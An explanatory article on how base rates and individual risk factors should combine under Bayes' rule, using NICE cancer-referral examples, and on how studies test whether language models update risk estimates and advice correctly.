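# Population base rates and individual risk factors in advice from language models

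## Base rates, risk factors and the advice that follows from them

People describe their symptoms and plans to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and ask how worried they should be. A good answer combines the base rate, which is how common an outcome is in a population, with risk factors, which are facts about a person that change the probability of that outcome. A model that relies too heavily on the base rate will give too little weight to what the person has said. Testing for this fault requires some probability theory and a rule for when a risk is large enough to act on.

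### One question from two people

Suppose Ann and Ruth, both 62, each ask a model whether they should worry about a backache that began ten days ago. Ann gives no other details, but Ruth mentions that she has gone from 80 to 74 kilograms over the past four months without trying.

Most backaches pass, so "probably nothing, keep moving and give it a few weeks" is decent advice for Ann. For Ruth it is bad advice. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes the guideline that family doctors in England and Wales use to decide whom to investigate for cancer. Under NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2015), last updated in April 2026, doctors should consider an urgent CT scan for pancreatic cancer when someone aged 60 or over has both weight loss and back pain. Ruth's weight loss would matter even without the backache. The guideline committee found that at her age an unexplained loss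 of more than 5% of body weight within six months goes with a cancer risk of 3% or more, though it had only one study to go on. None of this applies to Ann. (If her backache persists, NICE would have her doctor offer blood tests for myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, because of her age.)

No single reply can serve both women. Reassuring both would fail Ruth, but urging both to have a scan would put Ann, and the many people like her, through an anxious wait and a dose of radiation for very little benefit. The usual compromise, "most likely harmless, but see a doctor if you're concerned", leaves Ruth to make the judgement she was asking for.

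Ruth's weight loss is a red flag: a detail that should raise the estimated risk of something serious enough to change the advice.

### How much a detail should move the estimate

A conditional probability is the probability of an outcome given that some fact holds. Ann's question concerns the probability of cancer given a 62-year-old with a backache. Ruth's concerns the probability given all that and the weight loss. Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

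posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the new detail is known, and the posterior odds are the odds after. *Diagnostic tests 4* (Deeks and Altman, 2004) defines the likelihood ratio of a test result as how many times more likely patients with the disease are to have that result than patients without it. The same definition works for any detail a person might mention. A ratio of 1 means the detail doesn't change the odds, and a ratio below 1 means it lowers them.

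If a condition affects 1 person in 1,000, the prior odds are 1 to 999. A detail with a likelihood ratio of 50 raises the odds to 50 to 999, which is a probability of 50/1,049, or about 4.8%. The ratio of 50 was chosen for easy arithmetic and is not an estimate of how strong real red flags are.

Counting people gives the same answer. Among 100,000 people, 100 would have the condition. If half of those 100 have the detail, and so do 1% of everyone else, then 50 people have both the condition and the detail, and 999 have only the detail. Half the people with the condition therefore have the detail, but fewer than one in twenty people with the detail have the condition, and these two proportions are easy to confuse.

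The same detail leads to very different risks depending on where it starts:

| Base rate | Risk after a detail with likelihood ratio 5 | Risk after a detail with likelihood ratio 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.8% | 34% |

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1−p), so the example becomes −6.907 + 3.912 = −2.995, which converts back to 4.8%. The log-odds scale is useful for testing because a given detail should produce the same shift wherever the estimate starts. In percentage points, the shift depends on the starting risk. A likelihood ratio of 50 raises a risk of 0.1% to 4.8% and a risk of 50% to 98%.

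Two problems complicate marking a model's answer as right or wrong. Details can simply be added on the log-odds scale only if they are independent both among people with the condition and among people without it. Weight loss and poor appetite often occur together, so multiplying in a likelihood ratio for each would count some evidence twice. Weisenthal and Chowdhry (2025), in *The information mismatch, and how to fix it*, describe a related error in ordinary medical practice. A doctor estimates the chance of a clot in a leg vein from the patient's own features, such as swelling and a history of cancer, and then updates on an ultrasound using accuracy figures that ignore those features. This is correct only if the scan is equally accurate whatever the features, which they think is rarely true because more severe disease is often easier to detect.

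The other complication is that most likelihood ratios are known only approximately. Obradović and Ziegler (2026) note in *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* that the advice to clinicians in the medical literature is to repeat the calculation for every plausible value of a test's error rates and accept a range as the result. If the true ratio in the example is between 20 and 100, the risk is between 2% and 9%. A tester who requires a model to answer exactly 4.8% is asking for more precision than the evidence supports.

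### When a small risk is large enough

"Probably harmless" is true when the risk is 0.1% and still true when it is 4.8%, since about 95 in 100 people with this detail do not have the condition. A person given this advice therefore can't tell which risk applies to them. The two cases differ in whether the risk has passed the action threshold, the probability above which the benefits of a more cautious course outweigh its drawbacks.

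NICE uses a 3% risk of cancer as its threshold for urgent referrals and for urgent investigations such as brain scans and endoscopy. NICE says the recommendations in its previous guideline corresponded to widely varying risks, few of them below 5%. The group drafting the new guideline wanted to catch more cancers and agreed on 3% after weighing the financial costs and clinical drawbacks of referring and testing more people.

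A threshold can also come from a calculation. Let B be what acting gains for someone who has the condition, which is the same as the cost of missing that case. Let H be what acting costs someone who does not have it, which is the cost of a false alarm. If the probability of the condition is p, acting gains p × B on average and costs (1−p) × H. Acting is worthwhile when the gain is larger, that is, when

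p/(1−p) > H/B

and solving for p gives a threshold of 1/(1 + B/H). Pauker and Kassirer developed this line of reasoning in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the derivation. Putting 3% into the formula gives a B/H of about 32. NICE reached its figure by agreement and not by this formula, but a health service that acts at 3% is behaving as if one missed cancer were as bad as 32 false alarms. At 5% the ratio would be 19.

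The threshold also determines how strong a detail must be to count as a red flag. If the starting probability is 1 in 1,000, a detail needs a likelihood ratio of about 31 to raise it to 3%. A detail with a ratio of 10 would make the condition about ten times as likely, but the probability would still be only about 1%, too low to justify an urgent referral.

But NICE does not apply the 3% threshold to tests that family doctors can routinely order themselves, such as blood tests and chest X-rays, and it accepts a lower, unspecified threshold for children and young people. Nicholson, Funston and colleagues (2025), in *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?*, would set a threshold for each investigation, lower for cheap and harmless ones and higher for those like endoscopy that cost more and carry more risk. On the same reasoning, a chatbot's advice to book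 an appointment this week should have a lower threshold than a CT scan. If a needless appointment is a hundredth as bad as a missed case, the threshold for suggesting an appointment is about 1%.

The threshold also depends on the person's values. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment against the harms of the disease, so someone who minds the treatment twice as much has twice the threshold. They also adapt the model to decisions about preventing a future event, which is closer to what people ask when they describe a plan. In that version, the threshold is the harm of the precaution divided by the fraction of the risk it removes. For example, a precaution that halves the risk of an event and does comparable harm to 1 user in 100 is worth taking when the risk of the event is above 2%.

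### Whose base rate?

Ruth belongs to several groups: women, 62-year-olds, people with a backache, and people with a backache who have lost weight. Each group has its own cancer rate, and no fact about the world makes one group the right one for her. This is the reference class problem, where a reference class is the group whose rate serves as the starting point for an individual. "Individual risk" always means risk given a chosen set of facts.

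A blood test for ovarian cancer shows how much the choice can matter. The test measures the protein CA125, and until recently a level of at least 35 units per millilitre counted as abnormal. Nicholson and colleagues report that 9% of women with an abnormal result have ovarian cancer. But for a woman whose level is exactly 35, the risk is about 1%, because the 9% is an average that includes women with far higher levels. Age also matters because it affects a woman's prior odds of having the cancer. At a level of 38, the estimated risk is 0.6% for a woman of 45 and 3.1% for a woman of 70. In its April 2026 update, NICE replaced the single cut-off with age bands, so a level of 30 now leads to an ultrasound scan at 65 but not at 45.

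The narrowest group is not always the best one, because narrow groups contain few people, which makes their rates less certain, and because some facts about a person add little. NICE found that among the risk factors in the evidence it reviewed, only age and, for lung cancer, smoking significantly changed how well symptoms predict cancer. For other risk factors, including a family history, its recommendations are the same whether or not the person has them, with an exception for asbestos. This is a little surprising because, by Bayes' rule, anything that raises the odds of having cancer now should also raise the odds once a symptom appears. NICE's position therefore rests on what the studies could detect, and better studies could change it. Until then, a model that treats a symptom as more alarming because a relative had cancer is departing from the guideline.

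Philosophers have not resolved the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it arises for every major interpretation of probability, not just the one that identifies probabilities with frequencies. More recently, Jonathan Fuller proposed treating medical probabilities as degrees of belief about the individual case, and Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replied that this misidentifies the issue. A tester can evaluate a model without settling the dispute by fixing the facts the model receives and comparing its answer with the risk given those facts.

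### Two opposite errors, and the people who make them

In the worked example, the detail raises the probability from 0.1% to 4.8%. Someone who hears it can make two opposite errors. One is to fall back on the base rate, staying at or near 0.1% as if the person had mentioned nothing. The other is base-rate neglect, which means judging from the detail while ignoring how rare the condition is. Someone who ignored the base rate completely would in effect start from even odds and arrive at 98%. Both errors are large, and overcorrecting for one produces the other.

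The classic demonstration of base-rate neglect in people is Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They told 85 volunteers that psychologists had written descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions and gave the probability that each man was an engineer. By Bayes' rule, the odds should have been 5.44 times higher in the group told there were more engineers, whatever the descriptions contained. The average answers were 50% and 55%, a difference about an eighth as large as it should have been on the log-odds scale. One description, of a capable and well-liked man called Dick, gave no clue to his profession, and the median answer for him was 50% in both groups. When the volunteers had no description at all, they correctly answered 30% and 70%, so even an uninformative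 description was enough to make them ignore the base rate.

A few years earlier, experiments with a different kind of task had suggested the opposite. In a typical experiment, the experimenter drew poker chips from one of two bags with known mixtures of colours, and volunteers judged which bag it was. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that people usually changed their minds less than Bayes' rule requires, and that the shortfall was greater when each piece of evidence was stronger. Edwards, in *Conservatism in human information processing*, later estimated that it takes two to five observations to shift opinion as far as a single observation should. Someone who discounted the detail in the worked example to that degree would put the risk between 0.2% and 0.7%, well below 3%. Edwards's explanation was that people understood what each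 observation meant by itself but made mistakes when combining them. A language model might likewise describe a red flag correctly when asked about it directly, but fail to take it into account when giving advice.

*The base rate fallacy reconsidered* (Koehler, 1996) reviewed the literature on base-rate neglect and concluded that psychologists had overstated it. People almost always make some use of base rates (even the engineer study found a small, statistically significant effect), and they use them more when they have learned them from experience, when the problem is framed in frequencies, or when the base rate is more informative than the details about the individual. Koehler also objected to marking people wrong by Bayes' rule without checking that its assumptions hold or asking what they were trying to achieve. A published reply, *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), accepted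 much of the critique but defended laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard as still useful. That seems about right, since Bayes' rule is a fair standard when the tester has stated the base rate and the likelihood ratio, though a less secure one for a question like Ruth's. People neglect base rates in some tasks and rely on them too heavily in others, and a language model could do both as well, so a result from one kind of question would not settle how it behaves on another.

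### What the charge would require

A model falls back on base rates if it consistently moves its estimate by less than an informative detail warrants, measured on the log-odds scale. Showing this takes many cases, since any single estimate can be off by chance. The update slope is the change in the model's log-odds divided by the change the evidence warrants, so a slope of 1 is correct and anything lower is underweighting. In the worked example, a model that answered 0.1% both before and after the detail would have a slope of 0, and one that went from 0.1% to 0.7% would have a slope of about one half.

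Chatbots seldom give a number unasked, so in ordinary conversation the evidence that they considered a person's risk factors has to come from their advice. If a detail moves the risk across the threshold for action and the advice stays the same, as when Ruth gets the same advice as Ann, that is good evidence that the chatbot didn't take the detail into account.

Some answers resemble the fault without being instances of it. A model can tell Ruth that her backache is probably harmless if it also tells her to see a doctor promptly about the weight loss. It can also give two people the same advice when the detail that separates them leaves both below the threshold. A model that starts from too low a base rate but adjusts it by the right amount has made an error of fact rather than of updating. A model that puts the risk at 4.8% and still recommends waiting has made a mistake about the threshold.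 A fair test for the fault must also include cases in which the right response is to stay calm, because a model that reacted strongly to every detail, relevant or not, would pass any test made up only of red flags.

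## Testing whether a model updates as Bayes' rule requires

To calculate an update slope, a tester has to know how far the evidence should have moved the estimate. The tester can write a word problem that supplies every number needed to calculate the answer with Bayes' rule. The tester can also ask the model for its own base rate and how strong it thinks the evidence is, then check whether its final estimate follows from them. A third method is to ask a panel of experts how far a new fact should shift a diagnosis. Of the three methods, word problems have the most secure answers but least resemble a conversation about a backache, while expert panels have the least secure answers but resemble one most.

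### Word problems with every number supplied

Suppose machine A makes 60% of a factory's parts, with a defect rate of 5%, and machine B makes the other 40%, with a defect rate of 3%. For a defective part, the prior odds that it came from machine A are 60 to 40 and the likelihood ratio is 5/3, so the posterior odds are 5 to 2 and the probability is 5/7, or 71%. *DIAG* (2026), a paper on teaching mathematics to a student model, describes a student that answered 5/8 because it compared the two defect rates and left out the production shares. The student then checked that 5/8 and 3/8 add up to 1, but probabilities calculated this way always do, so the check could not reveal the error.

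This is base-rate neglect, but the problem is a poor test for it. The student's answer of 62.5% is not far from the correct 71%, and a model that made the opposite error, ignoring the defect and giving the base rate, would answer 60%. A tester who allowed for a little imprecision could not tell the two errors apart. The follow-up problem in *DIAG* cuts machine A's share of production to 1%, which lowers the correct answer to 1.66%, while the student's method still gives 62.5%. This clearly exposes base-rate neglect, but a model that ignored the defect would answer 1% and look almost right. A test that catches both errors needs a low base rate and strong evidence, as in the earlier worked example, where both errors give answers far from the correct one.

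Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, should solve such problems easily. As Vitali and Banaji (2026) note in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, language models have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and multiplying two ratios is much simpler. But there seem to be no published scores for the strongest models of late 2026 on a large set of these problems, so their competence here is inferred from their performance on harder mathematics.

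Coin flips make a slightly harder test because the evidence arrives piece by piece. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) adapted Phillips and Edwards's poker-chip experiments for language models. In one task, a model saw 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias, one per turn, and after each flip gave a probability that the next would be heads. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability is (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2), so six heads in eight flips gives 70%. The seven models came from the 2024 Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and had 3 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Their estimates usually moved in the right direction, but the smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones frequently went too far towards 0% or 100%.

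In another task, the models read a viewer's film ratings, inferred which of four types the viewer belonged to, and predicted the viewer's rating of one more film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. Testing only whether they could identify the type would have overestimated their ability.

### Checking a model against its own numbers

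For most questions people ask a chatbot, the tester does not know the probabilities needed to apply Bayes' rule. A coherence test uses the model's own estimates of them instead.

Vitali and Banaji tested GPT-4o (2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) on a problem about a man and a woman who work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Each model estimated the probability that the man was the doctor, then estimated it again after learning that the man (or, in half the sessions, the woman) had recently performed surgery. It also estimated the percentage of doctors and the percentage of nurses who perform surgery. Under Bayes' rule, the initial probability and these percentages determine what the updated probability should be. The models' updated estimates were close to this value, about as close as people's were in an earlier experiment.

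In 99–100% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. This makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so Bayes' rule gives an answer of 100% whatever the base rate. A problem like this can't show whether a model weighs a base rate against moderately strong evidence, as advice about symptoms requires. The order of the questions also had a large effect. When Claude gave the surgery percentages first, it answered exactly 100% in all 210 sessions, but when it gave them last, its median answer was 95%. Perhaps putting a figure on the evidence made the model give it more weight.

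Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, ran a coherence test without asking the models any questions. They used pre-trained models, which have learned only to continue text. Such a model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the researchers treated these probabilities as its beliefs. One of their examples concerns favourite authors:

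- The prior comes from a text that mentions a discussion of literature and continues "My favourite author is". The researchers compared the probability of "Jane Austen" as the next words with that of "William Shakespeare".
- The posterior comes from the same text with a sentence added before the ending, in which the writer expresses a preference for reading "social observers".
- The strength of the evidence comes from reversing the order. The text names the favourite author first, and the researchers compared the probability of the words "social observers" after Austen's name with their probability after Shakespeare's.

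These give two quantities for each pair of authors:

expected update = log [P(evidence | Austen) / P(evidence | Shakespeare)]

observed update = log [P(Austen | evidence) / P(Shakespeare | evidence)] − log [P(Austen) / P(Shakespeare)]

If a model follows Bayes' rule, its observed updates equal the expected ones. Imran and colleagues calculated both for 6,460 combinations across ten categories, using sentences written by GPT-4o. The Bayesian coherence coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed updates. It was positive for every model and tended to be higher in larger models, with a correlation of 0.906 between the coefficient and the logarithm of the number of parameters.

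But a high coefficient doesn't mean that the updates are the right size. A correlation stays the same if every update shrinks by the same factor, so a model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a coefficient of 1. The slope of observed against expected updates measures their size. This is the update slope with the model's own likelihood ratio as the standard, and it was below 1 for every model tested. The table gives a smaller and a larger model from each family.

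| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Coherence coefficient | Update slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.6 | 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.35 and 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12 | 0.51 and 0.68 | 0.34 and 0.40 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 and 10 | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.30 and 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 and 8.0 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.38 and 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 and 15 | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.39 and 0.48 |

Even the best of these slopes, 0.48, would be a serious fault in medical advice. A detail with a likelihood ratio of 50 would change the model's estimate only as much as a detail with a ratio between 6 and 7 should.

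It isn't clear how much of the shortfall is real. Imran and colleagues could not explain it, but they found that the slope was lower where the models gave the wording of the evidence a lower probability. This suggests a weakness in the measure. The probability of the exact words "social observers" after Austen's name depends on the phrasing as well as the meaning, so the expected update is a noisy estimate of the evidence's strength. This noise flattens the regression slope, so even a model that updated correctly would score somewhat below 1.

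Whether larger models appear more consistent with Bayes' rule also depends on the measure. In 2023, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr scored models by the size of their errors and found that GPT-4 was no more consistent with the rule than GPT-3.5. Imran and colleagues suspect that an error score penalises models for making more confident predictions.

A model can also be coherent but inaccurate. If its estimates wrongly put weight loss as equally common in people with and without pancreatic cancer, it would be coherent for the model to ignore Ruth's weight loss.

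### From pre-trained models to assistants

People with a backache ask an assistant for advice, and developers make assistants from pre-trained models through post-training. In post-training, the model first learns to imitate example dialogues and then to produce answers that people, or other models, rate highly. A pre-trained model's probability for "Jane Austen" is a forecast of what some writer would put next. After post-training, the probability reflects what a helpful assistant should answer, so it may respond differently to evidence. Users also see the assistant's written answer, often produced after some reasoning, rather than its probabilities. The largest model that Imran and colleagues tested had 15 billion parameters.

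*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) measured how post-training changes a model's response to a stated base rate. Six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo and Apertus families, judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The prompt stated that either 20% or 80% of the texts in the study came from an AI. Raising the base rate from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds by 16, so by Bayes' rule the log-odds a model assigns to AI authorship should rise by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. Before post-training, the models' log-odds rose by only 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, five of the six overshot, with rises of 3.67 to 10.93. A rise of 0.18 would, for example, move a probability from 48% to about 52%, while a rise of 10.93 would move one from 0.4% to about 99.6%.

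Post-training also made the models worse, on average, at telling the two kinds of text apart. Giving more weight to the stated base rate and discriminating less between individual cases is close to the fault that this reference is about, but there are several reasons for caution. The post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds in response to the texts as well as to the base rate. Under one of the two wordings, OLMo 2's use of the base rate did not increase relative to how much its answers varied from text to text. Naming the human share first instead of the AI share cut Gemma 3 4B's rise from 10.65 to 5.61. When Laubrock had the models judge whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, post-training improved answers that several of the models had got wrong. The models also had to answer in one word, with no room to reason. The study does show that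 post-training can reverse the direction of an updating error, so the low slopes of pre-trained models are weak evidence about assistants.

Probabilities inside a model can also differ from the ones it states. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, 2026) had post-trained open models of 20 to 70 billion parameters play games with hidden information, including a form of poker. They trained simple classifiers to recover facts such as an opponent's card from a model's internal states, and also asked the model directly. The classifiers were more accurate than the model's statements in four of the five tasks. The estimates they recovered drifted away from Bayes' rule as a game went on, and the models reacted too little to later rounds. This matters for testing long conversations, because a model that updates well on the first message may do worse by the tenth.

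### Overreaction to new data

Newer, more capable models have made the opposite error. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, choose experiments in areas such as protein engineering and catalysis. On each turn, the model saw the results so far and proposed the next batch of experiments. A second language model then read the first model's reasoning and estimated the probability the first model gave to each option being part of the best design.

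Nobody knew the correct likelihood ratios, so the researchers relied on a general principle: a rational person cannot predict the direction of their next update. A doctor who expects tomorrow's test to raise the estimated risk, on average, should raise the estimate today. If each change in a belief is plotted against the belief just before it, the slope should therefore be zero. A negative slope means that high estimates tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, as happens when earlier updates were too large. A positive slope means that beliefs become more extreme regardless of the evidence. The researchers also checked whether the amount the beliefs moved matched, on average, the amount of uncertainty the data removed, as it should.

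Both measures showed overreaction in every model and on every dataset. The result held when the researchers removed the chemical names, and even all the chemical context. It also held after they corrected for measurement noise, which can make a rational model appear to overreact. Beliefs moved most after the first batch of data, as if the models had largely discarded what they already knew about chemistry. The researchers conclude that the models did not cling to their prior beliefs.

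This is good evidence against the idea that frontier models are generally reluctant to move from what they already know. It is less informative about how they respond to individual details in a conversation. A model that never changed its estimates would score zero on both measures, the same as a perfect reasoner, so the method can't detect when a fact has no effect on the estimates. The model also receives experimental results as labelled data with instructions to use them, whereas a user may mention weight loss in passing. Akke and colleagues cite a 2025 study by He and colleagues that did find entrenchment when models forecast real events and reviewed academic papers by reasoning repeatedly without new data, so the setting clearly matters.

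### Asking doctors how far a fact should move a diagnosis

Script concordance testing, which medical schools use, comes closer to Ruth's case. An examinee reads a short case, considers a possible diagnosis, learns a new fact, and rates how the fact changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). Zero can be a correct answer, because some facts should not change the likelihood. An item based on Ruth might describe a 62-year-old with a ten-day backache, suggest pancreatic cancer, and then add the weight loss.

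A script concordance test has no calculated answer. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) explains that the score reflects how closely an examinee's judgements match those of a panel of experts. Usually the panel's most common answer earns full marks, and other answers earn part marks in proportion to how many experts chose them. If six of ten experts choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0, those answers earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17.

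McCoy and colleagues applied the method to language models in a preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (2025), and then in the journal *NEJM AI*. They collected 750 items from ten medical datasets, nine of them previously unreleased, and compared the models with 1,070 students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists). PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* gives the published scores. Among the ten models, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. Two models built for reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.5% and 52.1%. The reasoning models matched or beat the students on several tests, but none reached the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

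According to Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the models chose +2 and −2 too often and the neutral rating too seldom. McCoy and colleagues call this overconfidence, and it is the opposite of falling back on the base rate.

Part of this apparent overconfidence could come from using the doctors' ratings as the standard. If the doctors on the panels updated too little, as Phillips and Edwards's volunteers did, a model that updated correctly would look too extreme. But a strong rating for a fact that should change nothing is an error whether the standard is the doctors' ratings or Bayes' rule. The ratings also don't correspond to fixed changes in the odds, so a model could rate Ruth's weight loss +2 and still multiply the odds of cancer by 3 when it should multiply them by 30, and the test would not detect the error.

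A later test, *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used newer models and real records. It took 194 cases from emergency-room notes and revealed the evidence in stages, producing 787 items. It scored agreement with the physicians' consensus by a weighted kappa, where 0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement, and reversing the direction of an update is penalized more than being one step off. GPT-5.2, from late 2025, scored 0.677 without extended reasoning and 0.676 with it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.662 and 0.652 respectively. These scores are respectable, given that two physicians working independently chose exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time.

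Not all of the newer models reacted to everything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved a diagnosis up or down 737 times with extended reasoning and 418 times without it. GPT-5.2 did so 323 times with reasoning and 354 times without. How much a model reacts seems to depend on the model and its settings, so a result for one assistant would be a poor guide to another.

### Arithmetic errors and evidence left out

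A model that gives the wrong risk may have combined the evidence incorrectly, misestimated its strength, or not used it at all. To tell these errors apart, a tester has to examine each step separately, as Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) did in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*.

The researchers ran 6,600 sessions of an urn game in English with ten configurations of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. As in the poker-chip experiments, the model sees a chip and works out the probability that it came from the mostly red urn rather than the mostly blue one. It is then told that another participant drew a second chip from the same urn, and what colour that participant reported. These reports are true 80% of the time, but the model doesn't know this and has to state its estimate of the participant's reliability before it combines the two pieces of evidence.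 An estimate of one half means the report carries no information, and the researchers count that answer as declining to assess the report.

For example, suppose the urns are equally likely and the red one is 80% red, with the colours reversed in the blue one. Seeing a red chip raises the probability of the red urn to 80%. A report of a second red chip, from someone who is truthful 80% of the time, has a likelihood ratio of 0.68/0.32, or about 2.1, and raises the probability to 89%. A model that sets the reliability at one half stays at 80%. Its arithmetic is perfect and its answer is still wrong. (The analysis in fact assumes that the models combine the evidence correctly, so that any effect of who is reporting comes through the reliability they choose.)

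The models declined to assess 13% of reports when the prompt did not describe the participant, 77% when it described a Black elementary-school boy, and 17% when the boy was white. The reason they gave was impartiality, and when they did assess reports from Black participants, their assessments were slightly more trusting. Vitali and Banaji found a related disapproval of using statistics about social groups. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the Bayesian answer about the doctor and the nurse, but condemned a hypothetical person for giving the same answer.

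These rates reflect the models' caution about race, so they don't show how often a model would disregard weight loss. But the urn study shows a problem with averages that applies to any detail. An average update slope of 0.5 could mean that a model always moves half as far as it should, or that it uses the detail fully in half its answers and ignores it in the rest. In the second case, half the people in Ruth's position would get good advice and half would get the same advice as Ann. A tester therefore needs to look at the spread of the answers as well as the mean.

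Instructions did not fix the omissions. Warning the models that reports are sometimes inaccurate roughly doubled the rate of declining, and telling them to treat the descriptions as irrelevant made them decline most reports, even from participants with no description. More reasoning effort widened the racial gap. Feedback worked better. The researchers scored the models' trust over twelve rounds and revealed after each whether the report was true. By the last rounds, the gap in trust between Black and white participants with identical records had fallen below 0.02 in four of the five configurations tested. Telling a model to follow Bayes' rule may not help much. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models that heard evidence from a prosecution or a defence still departed from Bayesian updating when given that instruction.

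The emergency-room cases also suggest that the models have trouble judging what a fact implies. When Mehandru and colleagues added a physician's explanation of why the new evidence did or did not matter, GPT-5.2's agreement with the physicians rose from 0.677 to 0.795. The explanations contained no new facts about the patient, but some nearly gave away the answer. In one, the physician wrote that abdominal tenderness made a blood clot in the lung the least likely diagnosis. The gain therefore probably overstates how much the models already knew but failed to apply.

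Few of these failures are ordinary arithmetic errors. The student that answered 5/8 divided correctly but left out the production shares. The clearest errors in the size of an update were the low slopes of the pre-trained models, the overshooting on coin flips and the exaggerated response to a stated base rate. All three come from experiments that read the answer from a model's next-word probabilities without letting it reason first. In the medical and biochemical tests, which included models that could reason first, the most common error was treating new evidence as stronger than it was. In the urn game, it was giving a report no weight at all. None of the tests of reasoning assistants found a general tendency to update too little.

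If an assistant gives Ruth the same advice as Ann, it most likely either left the weight loss out of its estimate or misjudged how much weight loss changes the risk. A tester can check by supplying the base rate and the likelihood ratio and asking again. If the assistant then gives the right risk, the original error did not come from its arithmetic.

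## Testing a model's own risk estimates against population data

A coherence test cannot show whether a model starts from the wrong base rate for Ruth or misjudges how much her weight loss matters. To find out, a tester needs records of what happened to many real people, from a survey, a disease registry or a cohort (a group that researchers follow over time). The tester describes each person to the model, asks for the probability of some outcome, and compares the answers with how often the outcome occurred.

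### Turning records into questions

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, built a test of this kind from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey. They turned each record into a short list of facts about a person, such as age, sex and place of birth. They then told the model that the person had answered a survey of US residents in 2018, and asked whether the person's income was above or below $50,000. Naming the population matters because someone who fits the same description can have a different probability of earning above $50,000 in another country or year.

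Population data record outcomes, such as what each person earned, but not each person's risk. If a model gives someone a 30% risk and the outcome occurs, that one case can't show whether the forecast was accurate. The tester has to group people, either everyone who received a forecast of about 30% or everyone with the same traits, and compare the average forecast with the observed rate. The groups need to be large. If 3% of people with a given set of traits have cancer, a registry with 1,000 of them would contain about 30 cases, and chance alone could put the observed rate between about 2% and 4%.

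### Why good calibration can hide the fault

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of the people given a 30% risk should have the outcome. A model can be calibrated even if it ignores every personal detail, so calibration alone is not a sufficient test.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 people have a 5% risk and the other 100, who share a risk factor, have a 55% risk. On average, 45 people in the first group and 55 in the second will have the outcome, so the overall rate is 10%. A model that forecasts 10% for everyone is perfectly calibrated, since 10% of the people given that forecast have the outcome. But its forecasts don't distinguish the 100 people at high risk from the rest, so if the action threshold were 20%, none of them would get a warning.

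The Brier score does detect the difference. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Answering 10% for everyone scores 0.09. Answering 5% and 55% scores 0.0675. To see where the improvement comes from, group together the people who received the same forecast. The score then splits into three parts:

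Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average of (forecast − observed rate in the group)². Despite the name, a high value is bad, and perfect calibration gives 0.
- Resolution is the average of (observed rate in the group − overall rate)². It is high when the forecasts separate people at high risk from people at low risk.
- Uncertainty is overall rate × (1 − overall rate). It depends on the population, and no forecast can change it.

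Each average weights the groups by size. In the example, uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The constant forecast has a reliability and resolution of 0, so its score equals the uncertainty. The correct forecasts also have a reliability of 0, but their resolution is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.45² = 0.0225, which is the whole improvement in score over the constant forecast.

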